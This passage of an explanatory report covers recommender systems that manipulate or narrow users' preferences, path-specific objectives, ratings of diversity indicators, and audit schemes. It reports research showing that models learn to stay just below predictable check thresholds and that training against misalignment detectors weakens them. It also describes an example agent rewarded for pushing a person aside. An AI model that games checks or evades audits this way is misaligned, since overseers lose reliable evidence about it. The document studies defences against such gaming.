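Another approach is to train a system so that it is not rewarded for changing users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls something "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. A path-specific objective rewards a system for the effects of its actions, except effects produced by changing something delicate.

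For the news app, let E be the number of clicks that a feed would get from a reader with given preferences:

ordinary reward = E(feed, preferences that this feed produces)

path-specific reward = E(feed, preferences that a default feed would have produced)

Suppose a narrow feed makes a reader much more interested in immigration, and the app compares it with a varied one:

| Feed | Clicks with the preferences it produces | Clicks with the preferences a default feed would have produced |
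|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 9 | 6 |
| Varied | 8 | 7 |

Ordinary training produces the narrow feed because that feed changes the reader into someone who clicks more, while path-specific training produces the varied one. The developer can estimate the default preferences by simulating another policy (such as random recommendations), assuming a rule for how preferences normally change, or keeping them fixed at their current values.

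Farquhar and his coauthors illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route. The agent can take the long route for a reward of 1, or push the person into a river and take the short route for 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent values the short route as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. Similarly, the app could respond to a reader's new interest in science without having an incentive to create that interest.

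Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The objective slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. Preferences still changed, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

The main objection to removing a system's incentive to change people is that this protects them only if they are unlikely to be harmed by accident, a condition the researchers call stability. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. Carroll and colleagues likewise object that systems that can't plan to manipulate users may still influence them in consistently bad ways.

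An objective that ignores the benefits of changing preferences can't prevent narrowing that happens without changing them. In the earlier simulation of a news app, for example, stories about immigration grew to 88% of the feed even though the reader's preferences never changed.

The approach is also difficult to apply. The developer needs a causal model and some way to observe preferences or beliefs. Experiments alone generally can't identify the required effects over more than one step, so the developer has to rely on a simulator or extra assumptions. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. Suppose an AI tutor is rewarded when students pass a later exam. If the developer treats the students' beliefs as delicate, the tutor loses its incentive to teach them.

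Path-specific objectives remove one incentive for the system to manipulate people, but they don't give it an incentive to keep the feed varied. A diversity penalty does, so a developer could use both.

### Rating the indicators

The table rates indicators on whether software can calculate them from the system's outputs alone, whether the results arrive in time for training, how hard they are to game, and whether pushing them as far as possible would be harmless. The ratings are judgments based mostly on the arguments above, not on experiments in which systems were trained on each indicator.

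| Indicator | Outputs alone? | In time? | Hard to game? | Harmless at its extreme? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics, weighted by position | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Training, up to a limit |
| Coverage of topics | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Quick check |
| Average distance between items | Yes | Yes | No | No | Audit |
| Distance from a fixed target mix | Yes | Yes | Partly | If the target is good | Training |
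| Balance of viewpoints | Yes | Yes | No | No | Training up to a limit, and audit with human labels |
| Overlap between users' feeds | Yes | Yes | No | No | Audit |
| Serendipity | No | Partly | No | No | Audit with surveys |
| Change in preferences from a baseline | No | With a user model | Partly | No | Cautious training |
| Bubble Escape Potential | No | With simulated users | No | No | Audit, with both counts |
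| Response to evidence | No | No | Partly | If the target is 1 | Audit |
| Martingale Score of users' beliefs | No | No | No | No | Audit, with accuracy |
| Martingale Score of an assistant's reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | No | Experiments, with the Brier score |

Several of the ratings reflect what would happen if a system pushed an indicator to its extreme. Maximizing the effective number of topics would give every reader as much chess as news. Perfect balance between viewpoints would give a false claim as much space as a well-supported one. If no two people's feeds overlapped, nobody would have read the same story as their neighbors. Bubble Escape Potential is highest when users who explore see many more categories than passive users, so a system could raise it by showing passive users fewer categories.

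Penalizing changes in preferences needs particular caution. Carroll and colleagues point out that any list of "safe" changes will be incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless policies. In the extreme case, the penalty could stop people from developing new interests.

The best candidates for training are the position-weighted number of topics and the distance from a fixed target mix. Tests of users' beliefs are too slow for training but well suited to audits, because they measure reduced responsiveness to evidence much more directly than any count of topics does.

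An indicator used only for audits also doesn't have to be as hard to game, because training doesn't reward the system for gaming it. But developers can still game it if they know exactly what the auditor will ask.

### Combining training with audits

A sensible scheme is to train the system on exposure diversity, then use belief tests to decide whether to release it widely. Nobody seems to have tested a complete scheme like this for narrowing, so the case for it depends on the experiments above and on mathematical arguments about its parts.

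*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes rewarding a system for each requirement only up to a limit. If the limit is four effective topics, the app gets no extra reward for providing ten, so it can't compensate for one-sided political coverage by adding topics beyond the fourth.

They propose training on some requirements and testing on others drawn independently from the same collection. Failure on a requirement is the square of the amount by which the system misses its limit. The "misalignment gap" is:

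gap = average failure across all requirements − average failure on those used in training

If the gap is large, success in training overstates how well the system meets the other requirements. A small gap doesn't by itself show that the system meets them, because a system that fails every requirement equally also has a small gap.

With their simplest method, when all losses and limits are between 0 and 1, estimating the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and ten examples of each. (The formula is 8 ln(4/0.05)/0.1².) A few secret indicators therefore can't provide this guarantee. But the requirements can be as narrow as new readers seeing evidence on both sides of the rail dispute, and combining many disputes with many groups of readers would produce thousands. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of requirements on the list, so it doesn't cover beliefs unless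 the list includes tests of belief.

Some developers already separate the two kinds of test. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) describes a tool that scores an AI agent on 25 turns of conversation, then uses ten turns with different traps to decide whether it passes. For the news app, the auditor could withhold from the training team the claims, the strengths of evidence and the human viewpoint labels.

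The auditor should also hide the exact limits but register them in advance with an outside organization so that nobody can change them later. Wang and colleagues found weak evidence that models learn to stay just below a predictable threshold. The excess of answers just below the threshold was 3.6 percentage points larger when a fixed rule triggered checks during training than when checks were random. The 95% confidence interval, −0.2 to 7.6, includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

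Those checks used the gold score to change the model's reward, so they were part of training, and labels used this way can't also serve as an independent audit. For training with a limited budget for human labels, the results suggest that frequent checks with small fines work better than rare checks with large ones. The researchers kept the expected fine constant and varied how often they checked. With small fines and checks on 20% of answers, judges preferred the trained model to the original 71.4% of the time. With fines ten times as large and checks on 2% of answers, the figure was 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without checks. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

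Before releasing a new system, the developer can give it to a small random group of people, run the belief tests on them, and hold back the release if the results show harm. This uses the indicator to select systems rather than train them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* describes a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned AI 90% of the time, and a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass. If 90% of misaligned AIs fail it, half of the systems that pass will be aligned, compared with 10% before the test. If the developer instead trains every system until it passes, passing may be almost no evidence that a system is aligned.

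Selection is much less useful when good systems are rare and the test is weak. If only 1% of systems are good and they are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, an example also used in the post, about 2% of those that pass will be good. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad system will pass. If each bad version has a 10% chance of passing, a team that tries ten independent bad versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The auditor should count every attempt and retest any version that passes, using new people and new claims.

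After a failed audit, the training team will want to add the indicator that the system failed to the training penalty. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier post, argues that some indicators are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept for audits, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. If human labels show that the app's political stories are one-sided, adding a one-sidedness penalty may be the right fix. The auditor then needs new labels, made by different people using different criteria, before the next release.
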